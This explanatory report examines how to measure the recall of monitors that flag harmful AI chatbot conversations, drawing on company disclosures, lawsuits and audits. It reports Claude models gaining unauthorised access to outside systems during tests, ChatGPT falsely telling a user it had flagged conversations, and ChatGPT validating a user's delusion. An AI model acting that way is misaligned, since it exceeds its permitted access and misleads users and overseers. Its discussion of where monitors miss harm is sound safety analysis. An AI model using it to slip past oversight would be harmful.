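| 50% | 39% | 89% |

The range widens if some of the classifier's flags are wrong. Self-assessment may agree with the classifier partly because it flagged some of the same false alarms, or it may have avoided them all. If the classifier still catches 80% of the harm but one in ten of its flags is a false alarm, self-assessment's recall could be anywhere from 60% to 89%.

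The 1% false alarm rate has the same limitation. If the stronger classifier correctly flags 5,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 3,900 of those and 9,950 (1%) of the remaining 995,000. If the classifier missed 1,250 harmful conversations, any number of them could be among the 9,950, where they would count as false alarms even though self-assessment was right to flag them.

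Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Prothom Alo reports that in August alone it detected more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all linked to one customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the authorities. Such discoveries show that self-assessment is useful, but, like Roblox's counts of the cases it found, they don't show where in the range its recall lies.

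Agreement between monitors is an especially poor guide to the effect of conversation length. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 90% of harm in short conversations but only 50% in long ones, and self-assessment also flags 78% of what the classifier flags in both. The published agreement figure would be the same at both lengths, but the lowest possible recall of self-assessment would fall from 70% to 39%. If both monitors miss the same harmful passages because the surrounding conversation dilutes them, comparing the monitors won't reveal it.

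### Estimating total harm from two monitors

Two monitors can also provide an estimate of the harm that both of them missed. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Let *n*₁ be the number of harmful conversations that the first monitor catches, *n*₂ the number that the second catches, and *m* the number that both catch. The estimated total is

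*n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose one monitor catches 600 harmful conversations and a second catches 500, including 400 that the first also catches. The first monitor therefore catches 80% of the conversations that the second catches. If it also catches 80% of the harmful conversations that the second misses, its overall recall is 80%, and the total number of harmful conversations is 600 / 0.8 = 750. Together the monitors catch 700 different conversations, so both miss about 50.

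Reviewers have to confirm the flags first, because false alarms would inflate the estimated total. In the example with a million conversations, using unconfirmed flags would give an estimate of 5,000 × 13,850 ÷ 3,900, or about 17,800 harmful conversations, instead of the actual 6,250.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the monitors' errors are independent. It estimates the first monitor's recall as *m* ÷ *n*₂, the share of the second monitor's catches that the first also caught. Anthropic's 78% is the same kind of ratio, so treating it as true recall assumes that self-assessment catches the same share of the harm that the stronger classifier missed. The table shows what happens in four invented cases, some of which break that assumption.

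| Case | Caught by first monitor | Caught by second | Caught by both | Estimated total | True total | First monitor's estimated recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 600 | 500 | 400 | 750 | 750 | 80% | 80% |
| The same, plus 250 harmful conversations that neither can detect | 600 | 500 | 400 | 750 | 1,000 | 80% | 60% |
| Both catch 90% of an easy half and 20% of a hard half | 550 | 550 | 425 | 712 | 1,000 | 77% | 55% |
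| Each catches 90% of one half and 20% of the other | 550 | 550 | 180 | 1,681 | 1,000 | 33% | 55% |

In the second case, neither monitor can detect 250 of the conversations, perhaps because the users write in a private shorthand. Those conversations add nothing to any of the three counts, so the formula gives the same answer as if they didn't exist. In the third case, both monitors have some chance of catching each conversation, but the same ones are hard for both. Both catch the easy ones, and this large overlap makes their recall look much higher than it is. In the fourth case, the monitors have different strengths, so they overlap less than independent monitors would, and their recall looks lower than it is.

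Two language models reading the same text are more likely to resemble the third case than the fourth. They learned from largely similar writing, so an indirect remark that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. The Microsoft cascade is a mild example, since its two stages seem to have missed many of the same replies.

According to Prothom Alo, Anthropic's researchers removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the data used to train Claude's self-assessment, and Claude still caught 90% of such cases. This suggests that Claude doesn't need examples of every type of harm. But Claude would know about fraud and cyberattacks from its general training, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch types of harm nobody has described.

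The overlap method works better if the second source of catches isn't a model reading the transcript. Complaints from users or their families would qualify, although they too miss harm that nobody notices. Reading a random sample of the conversations that neither monitor flagged would test the assumption directly.

### Searching contractor chats after the fact

Harm can also get through when nothing acts on a monitor's flags. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed such a gap, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes in detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had no effect on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the company's models and give feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

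The cause was a setting that *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) traces to internal testing. It turned off blocking and, by accident, the logging of flags, so reviewers saw nothing. The system's recall on this traffic was therefore zero, regardless of the classifiers' recall in tests.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have both harmless and harmful uses.

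Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That may well be right. But according to The Next Web, staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so their review shows how accurate the flags were but provides no estimate of how much Sonnet 5 missed.

Even if staff had read 5,000 unflagged exchanges at random and found nothing, as many as 80,000 harmful ones could have remained among the 133 million. Staff could have learned more from the red-teaming transcripts, which work like the planted messages in the Twitch audit. Anthropic presumably knows, or could find out, how many of them contain requests for dangerous biological information. Sonnet 5's 378 flags would mean a recall of about 95% if there were 400 such transcripts, but only 19% if there were 2,000. Even a high recall would apply only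 to requests written the way red-teamers write them.

The gap was a failure of coverage, and Anthropic wrote that finding it suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Another of its searches in 2026 had a similar gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns test sessions in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the AI-assisted search that selected those transcripts had missed others in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident.

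Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. As in Microsoft's cascade, a first stage looked for simple signs, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is reassuring, and the overlap formula would put the total at four, since the first search found three incidents and the second found those three plus one more. But the searches were not independent. Anthropic knew what the incidents looked like before the second search, and an incident with none of the signs the first stage looked for would never have reached Claude. The sample is also very small. Even if the known incidents were a fair sample of all incidents, a search that finds four out of four could have a true recall as low as 40%.

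## ChatGPT's self-harm flags and parental alerts

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its moderation system had flagged hundreds of messages in his conversations and that the company never acted on the flags. If so, a monitor with higher recall would have made little difference.

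### The flags alleged in Raine v. OpenAI

According to the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's law firm, OpenAI's system gave every message and uploaded image a probability score for self-harm, violence and other categories. The firm says the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm between September 2024 and April 2025, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have done so, referred Adam for help or sent messages to human reviewers.

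On these figures, the choice of threshold explains little. A 90% threshold would have discarded 94% of the flags but still left 23 chances to act. A test of conversation-level recall would have counted this case as a success because it requires only one flag.

The system also missed the last photograph Adam sent, on the day he died, scoring it 0% for self-harm despite months of flagged messages. A stateless monitor can't use that history because it assesses each message on its own.

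Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. His use of ChatGPT also rose, from "a few dozen chats per day" in January to more than 300 by April. If "chats" means messages, the system flagged about 1% of them at both times. A running score based on the share of suspicious turns, like Corll's, would have stayed almost flat, while a weekly count of flags would have risen about eightfold.

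It is unclear whether OpenAI's systems recorded these scores at the time. The family's lawyers describe them as real-time tracking, but they attribute the last photograph's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. Tech Policy Press found the same counts in the original complaint, which the family filed before OpenAI would normally have had to hand over internal records. The lawyers may therefore have run the saved messages through the tool afterwards. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, and the company's own logs might differ.

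The figures also can't be used to calculate recall, the share of harmful messages that were flagged, because nobody has published labels for all of Adam's messages. The lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but a mention can be a referral to a helpline. They also cite OpenAI documentation that claims up to 99.8% accuracy at detecting self-harm content, but accuracy is a poor measure when such content is rare.

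OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Both sides' counts could be correct, because OpenAI's count covers the chatbot's replies and the family's covers a monitor's output. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still give dangerous replies in between.

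None of these claims has gone to trial yet. In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered the coordination of 12 cases against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The motion for coordination discusses Raine, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a product, which matters because product liability law doesn't apply to services. Families were still bringing related claims in October 2026, including one over an epilepsy patient's death described in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

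### From a flag to an action

The share of dangerous conversations an operator acts on equals the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of correctly flagged conversations the operator acts on. If a monitor flags 95% of dangerous conversations and the operator acts on 10% of those, the operator acts on 9.5% of all dangerous conversations. Raising recall to 100% would increase this to only 10%, while acting on half of the flagged conversations would increase it to 47.5%.

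OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued the company, described its safeguards. Classifiers automatically blocked replies they judged to violate the chatbot's safety training. When OpenAI detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to human reviewers, who could ban an account or refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, and the post mentioned no human review for them. The main response it described for users who wrote about suicide came from the chatbot itself, which was trained to be supportive and recommend a helpline.

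OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not involving the police. This is a serious concern because a false alarm that sends police to someone's home does much more harm than an unnecessary help banner like the one on Claude.ai. But it still allows gentler actions, and OpenAI soon announced a plan to pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which it said follows safety guidelines more consistently. In September 2025, OpenAI also introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent to certain dangerous conversations.

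### OpenAI's figures for long conversations

OpenAI has also commented on what happens to its safeguards as conversations grow longer. Most of these statements are about the chatbot.

| Date | OpenAI's statement | Chatbot or monitor |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long conversations | Chatbot |
| August 2025 | Some content gets through because a classifier underestimates its severity | Monitor, with no mention of length |
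| October 2025 | The latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations | Chatbot |
| May 2026 | Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide or self-harm | Chatbot |

In the August statement's example, a chatbot correctly recommends a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. A separate monitor could catch that answer. But the guard models in *LongGuard* also missed more harm as the text grew longer, so the chatbot and its monitor could both become less reliable in the same conversation.

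The Raines' lawyers cite a related result from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. These scores also measure the chatbot's replies. If the multi-turn tests used harder requests, that could explain some of the drop.

The 95% figure comes from a test in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI built the test from realistic situations in which the model was especially likely to fail, so the failure rate in ordinary traffic should be lower. The 50% improvement OpenAI reported in May 2026 is harder to interpret because the announcement gives no starting point. If it is a relative increase, safe responses could have gone from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

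OpenAI has not published a recall figure with any of these announcements, but it acknowledged in an October 2025 footnote that useful recall requires tolerating some false alarms. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that prevalence, if a monitor had 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, about 4% of the messages it flagged would contain such signs.

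OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. According to Santa Clara University, OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change materially. Because the estimates depend partly on what OpenAI's detection methods miss, they can't be used to independently check those methods.

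### Classifiers run over the Brooks transcript

An outsider can sometimes test detection on a real conversation if the user shares the transcript. Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript from him, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. The transcript was about a million words long, roughly 30 times the length of the longest text in *LongGuard*.

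Adler ran published classifiers over the messages after the fact. According to the marketing agency Winsome Marketing's account of his analysis, OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect the kind of excessive validation ChatGPT gave Brooks. As in the Raine case, existing software seems to have been able to detect at least some of the warning signs. A classifier that judges individual messages could find them without processing a million words at once.

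But the analysis can't measure recall, because it covers only one conversation, which Adler already knew had gone badly. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate. Chatbots often agree with their users, so a classifier that looks for agreement might flag many harmless conversations about recipes or essays. The analysis also doesn't show whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live traffic at the time or, if it was, what the company did with the results.

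Users can't reliably find out whether a conversation has been flagged by asking ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversations to OpenAI. A user who believes this may wait for the company to respond instead of looking for help elsewhere. ChatGPT can also make the opposite error. In a later test, it told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were switched on.

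### Parental alerts on new and old accounts

That later test came from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised stronger protections, including alerts about eating disorders as well as suicide, self-harm and violence. Parents can receive these alerts by email, text message or push notification, but only after linking their account to their teenager's.

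Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports a test of when parental alerts arrive. Like the Twitch audit, the test used planted cases. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played four invented teenagers: one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. Their conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and each contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. None of the conversations produced an alert.

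The institute did receive four alerts in its wider testing of ChatGPT's replies, which ran for weeks and used older accounts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline.

| Linked accounts | Prompts sent | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Up to an hour of conversation each | Not counted; all conversations explicit | 0 | – |
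| One account before the August launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| One account after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Dividing the number of alerts by the number of prompts would not give the monitor's recall, because the prompts covered many conditions for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts, and the system may deliberately avoid sending a parent the same warning twice. Still, no further alert came for either topic as the conversations continued. The alerts sent after the launch also did not include the time of the worrying conversation, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or several days old.

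The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time would be unprotected, even after months of using ChatGPT for homework.

OpenAI offered another explanation when it reviewed a draft of the report. Accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, a requirement the company has since added to a help page. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. It did not publish how many fell into each group, and the strength of its evidence depends on that number. If 13 accounts were eligible, the absence of alerts would suggest, with 95% confidence, that such conversations trigger an alert less than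 21% of the time. If only four were eligible, the rate could be as high as 53%.

The waiting period may explain some of the missing alerts, but it also leaves a gap in protection. A parent who links an account because of an immediate worry would reasonably expect alerts to work that evening.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* also reports that ChatGPT failed to direct teenagers to appropriate help in more than a quarter of the situations that called for it. That figure measures the chatbot's replies, not a monitor's performance.

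### Inferring what happened inside

A parent receives an alert only if the monitor flags something, the flag passes any further rule or review, and OpenAI delivers the message. OpenAI's description of how it enforces its rules says that some cases go to detailed human review, while others can be dismissed as low risk. If self-harm alerts pass through a similar step, the monitor might have flagged every one of the institute's conversations and a later step might have stopped the alerts. The missing alerts are therefore only weak evidence about the monitor, though they are strong evidence about the service a parent gets.

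The role of account history is also uncertain, because the new accounts differed from the older ones in other ways. The new accounts were free, while the account used before the launch and at least one that received an alert afterwards were paid. The testers also used different prompts and kept the new accounts active for much less time. Alerts about eating disorders went live only on 10 September, so earlier conversations on that subject could not have triggered one.

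Chance could produce a similar pattern even if the system had no memory. The older accounts received four alerts from 792 prompts that called for a crisis resource, or about one in 200. If every such prompt had the same independent chance of causing an alert, and 13 new accounts each sent 20 of them, there would be a 27% chance that none of the 13 would receive an alert. The explicit language in the new conversations makes this explanation less favorable to OpenAI, because a system that responded to severity should have been more likely to send an alert there.

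A better experiment would vary one thing at a time. Testers could link all the accounts a day in advance, give half of them weeks of ordinary homework questions and the other half weeks of sensitive conversations, and then send the same explicit disclosure from each. If only the accounts with sensitive histories produced alerts, the institute's explanation would be much stronger. The testers would still need OpenAI's flags to learn whether the monitor had missed the disclosures from the other accounts. The institute asks OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long it should take, and to share its internal safety assessments.

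Outside reports of real cases leave the same uncertainty. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, 23 days before he died, the boy asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. His parents allege that OpenAI failed to notify them even though it could flag dangerous conversations. If their ChatGPT accounts were not linked to his, the system could not have alerted them, whatever the monitor detected.

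The institute compares ChatGPT with mental health apps designed for teenagers, where the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. It accepts that a service as large as ChatGPT may need a different mechanism. If only a few per cent of flags are correct, calling parents after every flag would produce mostly false alarms, and a false alarm can harm a teenager whose home is unsafe. These are reasons to choose carefully what each flag triggers, but they are less convincing as a defence of sending parents no alert at all after an hour of explicit disclosures.

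### Real incidents replayed through ten moderation systems

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested existing moderation systems on a wider set of failures to find out how many they would have prevented. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and selected 68 harmful conversations between real users and AI systems, all with credible evidence of what both sides wrote. They then made a harmless version of each conversation by rewriting the AI's replies.

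The researchers replayed conversations turn by turn for systems that could take in the context. For the others, they submitted each message separately and counted the conversation as caught if the system flagged any message. The table gives results for the ten moderation systems and for three general language models given written instructions.

| System | Incidents caught, of 68 | Share caught | Harmless versions flagged |
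|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76% | 51% |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 69% | 12% |
| Lakera | 38 | 56% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50% | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 49% | 1% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 43% | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 12% | 0% |
| Perspective | 7 | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions | 61 | 90% | 7% |
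| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with instructions | 60 | 88% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions | 51 | 75% | 3% |

(The false alarm rates here come from the paper's counts. The column that the paper labels as a false positive rate is actually 100% minus precision.)

OpenAI's moderation tool, the one cited in the Raine complaint, caught only eight incidents, or 12%. More than a third of the incidents reviewed involved misinformation, and others involved a company's chatbot embarrassing its owner, neither of which the tool is designed to detect. The results aren't broken down by type of harm, so the tool's recall on incidents involving vulnerable users is unknown, and the 12% isn't a measure of how often it catches messages about self-harm.

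Context probably also mattered. Five of the ten moderation systems handled single messages, and the other five assessed only the last message or turn. The researchers told the general models to consider the entire conversation and gave them definitions of the same ten hazards they had used to label the incidents. The general models' much higher recall could come from the context, the definitions or their greater ability, and the test can't separate the three.

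The scoring was also lenient toward systems that judged single messages. In the harmful version, a flag on the user's message counted as a catch. In the harmless version, the researchers checked only the AI's replies, so a flag on the same user message could not count as a false alarm.

Publicly reported incidents are biased in the other direction. When a company's monitor blocks a harmful reply, there is usually no incident to report, so the collection leaves out many cases that monitors handle well. Recall on these 68 conversations may therefore be lower than recall on all harmful conversations. With so few cases, the 12% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 22%, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark. The results date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

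The test also counts an incident as preventable once a system flags it, which is true only if the operator acts on the flag in time.

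## How to measure a monitor's recall at different conversation lengths

None of the companies discussed so far has published its monitor's recall at different conversation lengths. Social-media moderation has methods that could measure this, such as reading random samples of unflagged items, weighting the results to match real traffic, and planting known examples. But platforms and researchers developed these methods mostly for single posts, so the methods need changes to work on a monitor that follows a whole conversation.

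An audit starts with a written definition of harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", where an eval is a test of a model. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wants developers to define what they are measuring before they test anything. The advice concerns chatbots' behaviour, but it matters just as much for monitors, because auditors can't count what a monitor missed until they have defined harm.

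Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, show how much the definition of a harm can affect the miss rate. At Cisco, they write "constitutions", long documents that each define one category of harm and settle its borderline cases, and a language model follows these to label conversations. Their first harassment constitution led to a miss rate of 65% on a set of test requests. Much of that rate came from how the document defined harassment. It explicitly excluded political criticism of public figures, and 17 of the 26 misses were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. A revised version cut the miss rate to 48%.

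### Sampling conversations and labelling turns

The operator of a conversation monitor should sample whole conversations, rather than judging each message separately as a platform can with posts. Readers should mark every harmful turn and the point where the harm begins. One reading of each conversation is then enough to calculate recall by conversation, recall by turn, and the delay between the start of the harm and the monitor's flag.

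Berlin and Swanda's constitutions give each conversation two labels, one for a user's intent to cause or obtain harm and one for harmful content. An audit could similarly record both the turn where the user first shows signs of risk and the turn where the chatbot first produces harmful content. If a user hints at suicide at turn 12 and the chatbot gives a dangerous reply at turn 40, the audit should start timing at turn 12 for a monitor that shows a help banner and at turn 40 for one that blocks replies.

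Sampling theory for single posts usually treats each one as a separate piece of evidence. A monitor's results on turns from the same conversation tend to be alike, so each extra turn adds less information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of harmful turns per conversation, and *ρ* is the correlation between the monitor's results on two harmful turns from the same conversation. If *ρ* is 0, the turns can be treated as independent. If *ρ* is 1, the monitor catches either all the harmful turns in a conversation or none, so labelling more than one adds no information.

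Suppose readers find 100 harmful conversations with ten harmful turns each, the monitor catches 600 of the 1,000 turns, and *ρ* is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 turns give about as much information as 270 independent ones. The margin of error on the 60% recall is therefore 6 percentage points, compared with 3 if all the turns were treated as independent. If the same 1,000 turns came from only 20 conversations, the design effect would be 15.7 and the margin 12 points. Reading more conversations therefore improves the estimate much more than labelling more turns in each.

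The operator has to estimate *ρ* from its own labels, but data from a large collection of chats suggest it is above zero. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) studied 777,453 conversations from 2023, mostly from a site where people compare chatbots. It searched the users' messages for a list of abusive phrases and added flags from OpenAI's moderation tool. At least one of the two methods flagged 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations. Conversations averaged 1.9 user turns, so if flags were independent, about 9% of conversations would have had at least one. Variation in conversation length explains part of the gap, and the clustering of flags within conversations probably explains the rest, although these are flags rather than misses.

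Separate conversations can also be near-copies. In the same collection, 37.4% of flagged turns exactly repeated an earlier flagged turn, often because users had pasted in a widely shared prompt. A hundred conversations that open with the same pasted text amount to roughly one test of the monitor. The audit should group such copies into one cluster, and likewise group conversations from the same user.

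### How many conversations each length needs

If true recall is *p* and the operator wants a margin of error of *d*, the number of harmful conversations it needs is approximately

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

The number of harmful conversations needed is largest when *p* is 50%, where a margin of 10 percentage points requires 96. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for grants, suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex test with many turns. But each length band needs 96 harmful conversations. Dividing 100 among four bands leaves 25 in each, with a margin of about 20 points.

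Few conversations are harmful and few are long, so the audit finds very few that are both. The table uses hypothetical traffic in which 1% of conversations at each length are harmful.

| Turns in the conversation | Conversations per month | In a random sample of 10,000 | Harmful ones expected in that sample | Harmful ones in the whole month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 900,000 | 9,000 | 90 | 9,000 |
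| 11 to 100 | 95,000 | 950 | 9.5 | 950 |
| Over 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |

The random sample contains almost enough harmful short conversations to reach the target, but it will often contain no harmful long ones. Although sampling each length band separately lets researchers choose how many conversations of each length to read, harmful long conversations are still rare. Readers would have to go through about 9,600 conversations of more than 100 turns, nearly two months of traffic, to find 96 harmful ones. If each conversation has 200 turns of 100 words, it takes about 80 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so reading all of them would take nearly 13,000 hours.

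Even then, the audit might not detect a decline in recall. With 96 harmful conversations in each of two bands, the margin of error on the difference in recall is about 14 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 65%, the operator would need about 325 harmful conversations in each band.

### Oversampling flagged conversations

Operators can somewhat reduce the number of conversations they read by dividing each length band into flagged and unflagged conversations, sampling the flagged ones more heavily, and reweighting the results as platforms do. For each category of harm, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 chatbot conversations that Cisco's system suspected and 1,000 that it considered negative, then weighted the two groups to match production traffic. The rate for harassment in that traffic was 0.88%, so each suspected conversation represents 44 in every million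 and each negative one represents about 991.

The study measured how consistently different models labelled the sampled conversations, so it gives no recall figure for a monitor. Its negatives also came from conversations the paper calls "conservative-negative". If that means ones the system classified with confidence, the sample leaves out borderline cases. A recall audit has to include borderline cases because misses are likely to be most common among them.

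The weighting also makes the labels look more reliable than they are for suspected conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 disagreed about harassment intent in only 0.7 conversations per 1,000. A single disagreement among the 1,000 negatives would have added 0.99 per 1,000, so all the disagreements must have been among the 200 suspected conversations. The weights imply about 16 of them, or 8%. Berlin and Swanda report as few as 16 harassment positives in some of their data, so 16 disputed labels could greatly change a recall estimate.

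Oversampling also does little to help with the harder half of the problem, which is estimating how many harmful conversations the monitor misses. In the invented traffic above, suppose the monitor flags 150 of the 5,000 long conversations and readers confirm 30 as harmful. They then read 1,000 of the 4,850 unflagged ones and find four harmful ones, which implies about 19 misses and a recall of 61%. But with only four finds, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 38% to 85%, so even after reading 1,150 long conversations, the readers can't tell whether the monitor is poor or quite good.

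In a smaller, real example, Zeng and colleagues checked 29 turns that neither of their detectors had flagged and found four missed cases, or 13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. About 95% of all turns were unflagged. If the 29 were a fair sample, the detectors' combined recall was between 15% and 49%, even if every flag was correct.

### Separating length from what comes with it

Even if an operator has enough long conversations and finds lower recall in them, length may not be the cause, because long conversations differ from short ones in other ways.

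Long and short conversations may contain different kinds of harm. If long ones contain more veiled harm, overall recall will fall with length, just as a filter's recall depends on a platform's mix of explicit and implicit hate. The operator can check for this by calculating recall separately for each kind of harm, then averaging the results with the same weights at every length.

In Zeng and colleagues' data, the kind of abuse changed over a conversation. Attempts to override a chatbot's rules were concentrated in the first message, whereas insults and threats built up later. The moderation tool flagged between 0.20% and 7.03% of first messages for harassment or hate, depending on the chatbot. Users sent these messages before the chatbot had written anything, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the difference came from whom each chatbot attracted. An audit that compared long chats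 on a companion app with short ones on a homework helper could similarly mistake a difference in users for an effect of conversation length.

Longer conversations also offer more chances for harmful content to appear and for the monitor to flag it. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic recommends judging the complete conversation and failing a chatbot if any reply is inappropriate. Under that rule, long conversations fail more often even if every reply carries the same risk. Similarly, counting one flag anywhere as a catch inflates a monitor's recall in long conversations. The audit should therefore also report recall on the first harmful turn alone and the false alarm rate on harmless conversations of the same length.

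A monitor that ends conversations can distort the comparison even more. Suppose 1,000 conversations turn harmful at turn 5 and would all continue to turn 100 if nothing stopped them. The monitor flags 700 of them at turn 5 and ends them, and the other 300 continue. If the operator sorts them by final length, recall is 100% in short conversations and 0% in long ones, although the monitor's task was the same in all of them. A help banner could have a similar but weaker effect if some users stop chatting after they see it. PsychoPass had a related problem because its attempts ended on success, so it cut all conversations to equal length.

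The better solution for a recall audit is to sort harmful conversations by prefix length at onset. All 1,000 conversations in the example then fall in the five-turn band, where recall is 70%. Harmless conversations have no onset, so the operator can instead measure false alarms at the same prefix lengths. Conversations that the monitor ended still provide no evidence about harm that would have begun later, such as at turn 50.

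### The same exchange after 5, 50 and 200 turns

Adjusting a natural sample corrects only for differences that someone recorded. Business Standard reports that Anthropic distinguishes observational tests of how a model behaves from causal tests of whether a particular change altered its behaviour. A matched test is a causal test of whether conversation length affects the monitor's recall. The operator places the same harmful exchange after 5, 50 and 200 turns of the same real dialogue, then runs the monitor turn by turn, as it would run live. The harm, the user and the subject of the surrounding conversation stay the same each time.

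Matching also reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose the operator tests 200 exchanges, and the monitor catches 150 of them after 5 turns and 130 after 200 turns. It catches 30 exchanges only in the short version and 10 only in the long one. Recall drops by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6 points. With two unrelated groups of 200 exchanges, the margin would be 9 points, and each group would need almost 440 exchanges to reduce it to 6.

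Each harmful exchange needs a harmless counterpart at the same three positions, for example a nurse's question about a dangerous dose in place of a suicidal user's. Otherwise, a monitor that flagged everything more often after 200 turns would appear to have improved. People should also check that the background dialogues are harmless. *LongGuard* screened them with guard models, which makes false alarms look rarer. If 200 exchanges share only ten background dialogues, the results are clustered again and the design effect applies.

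The main weakness of a matched test is that the harmful exchange is artificially joined to an earlier conversation. A conversation about a kitchen renovation that suddenly turns to self-harm may be easier to flag than one that gets there gradually. Testers can instead take real conversations in which harm began after at least 200 turns and delete the oldest turns, leaving the last 200, 50 or 5 before the same harmful exchange. This avoids an artificial join, but the deleted turns may include something the monitor needed, such as a user's explanation of a private shorthand. If recall falls with length in both tests, neither the join nor the missing context is likely to fully explain the drop.

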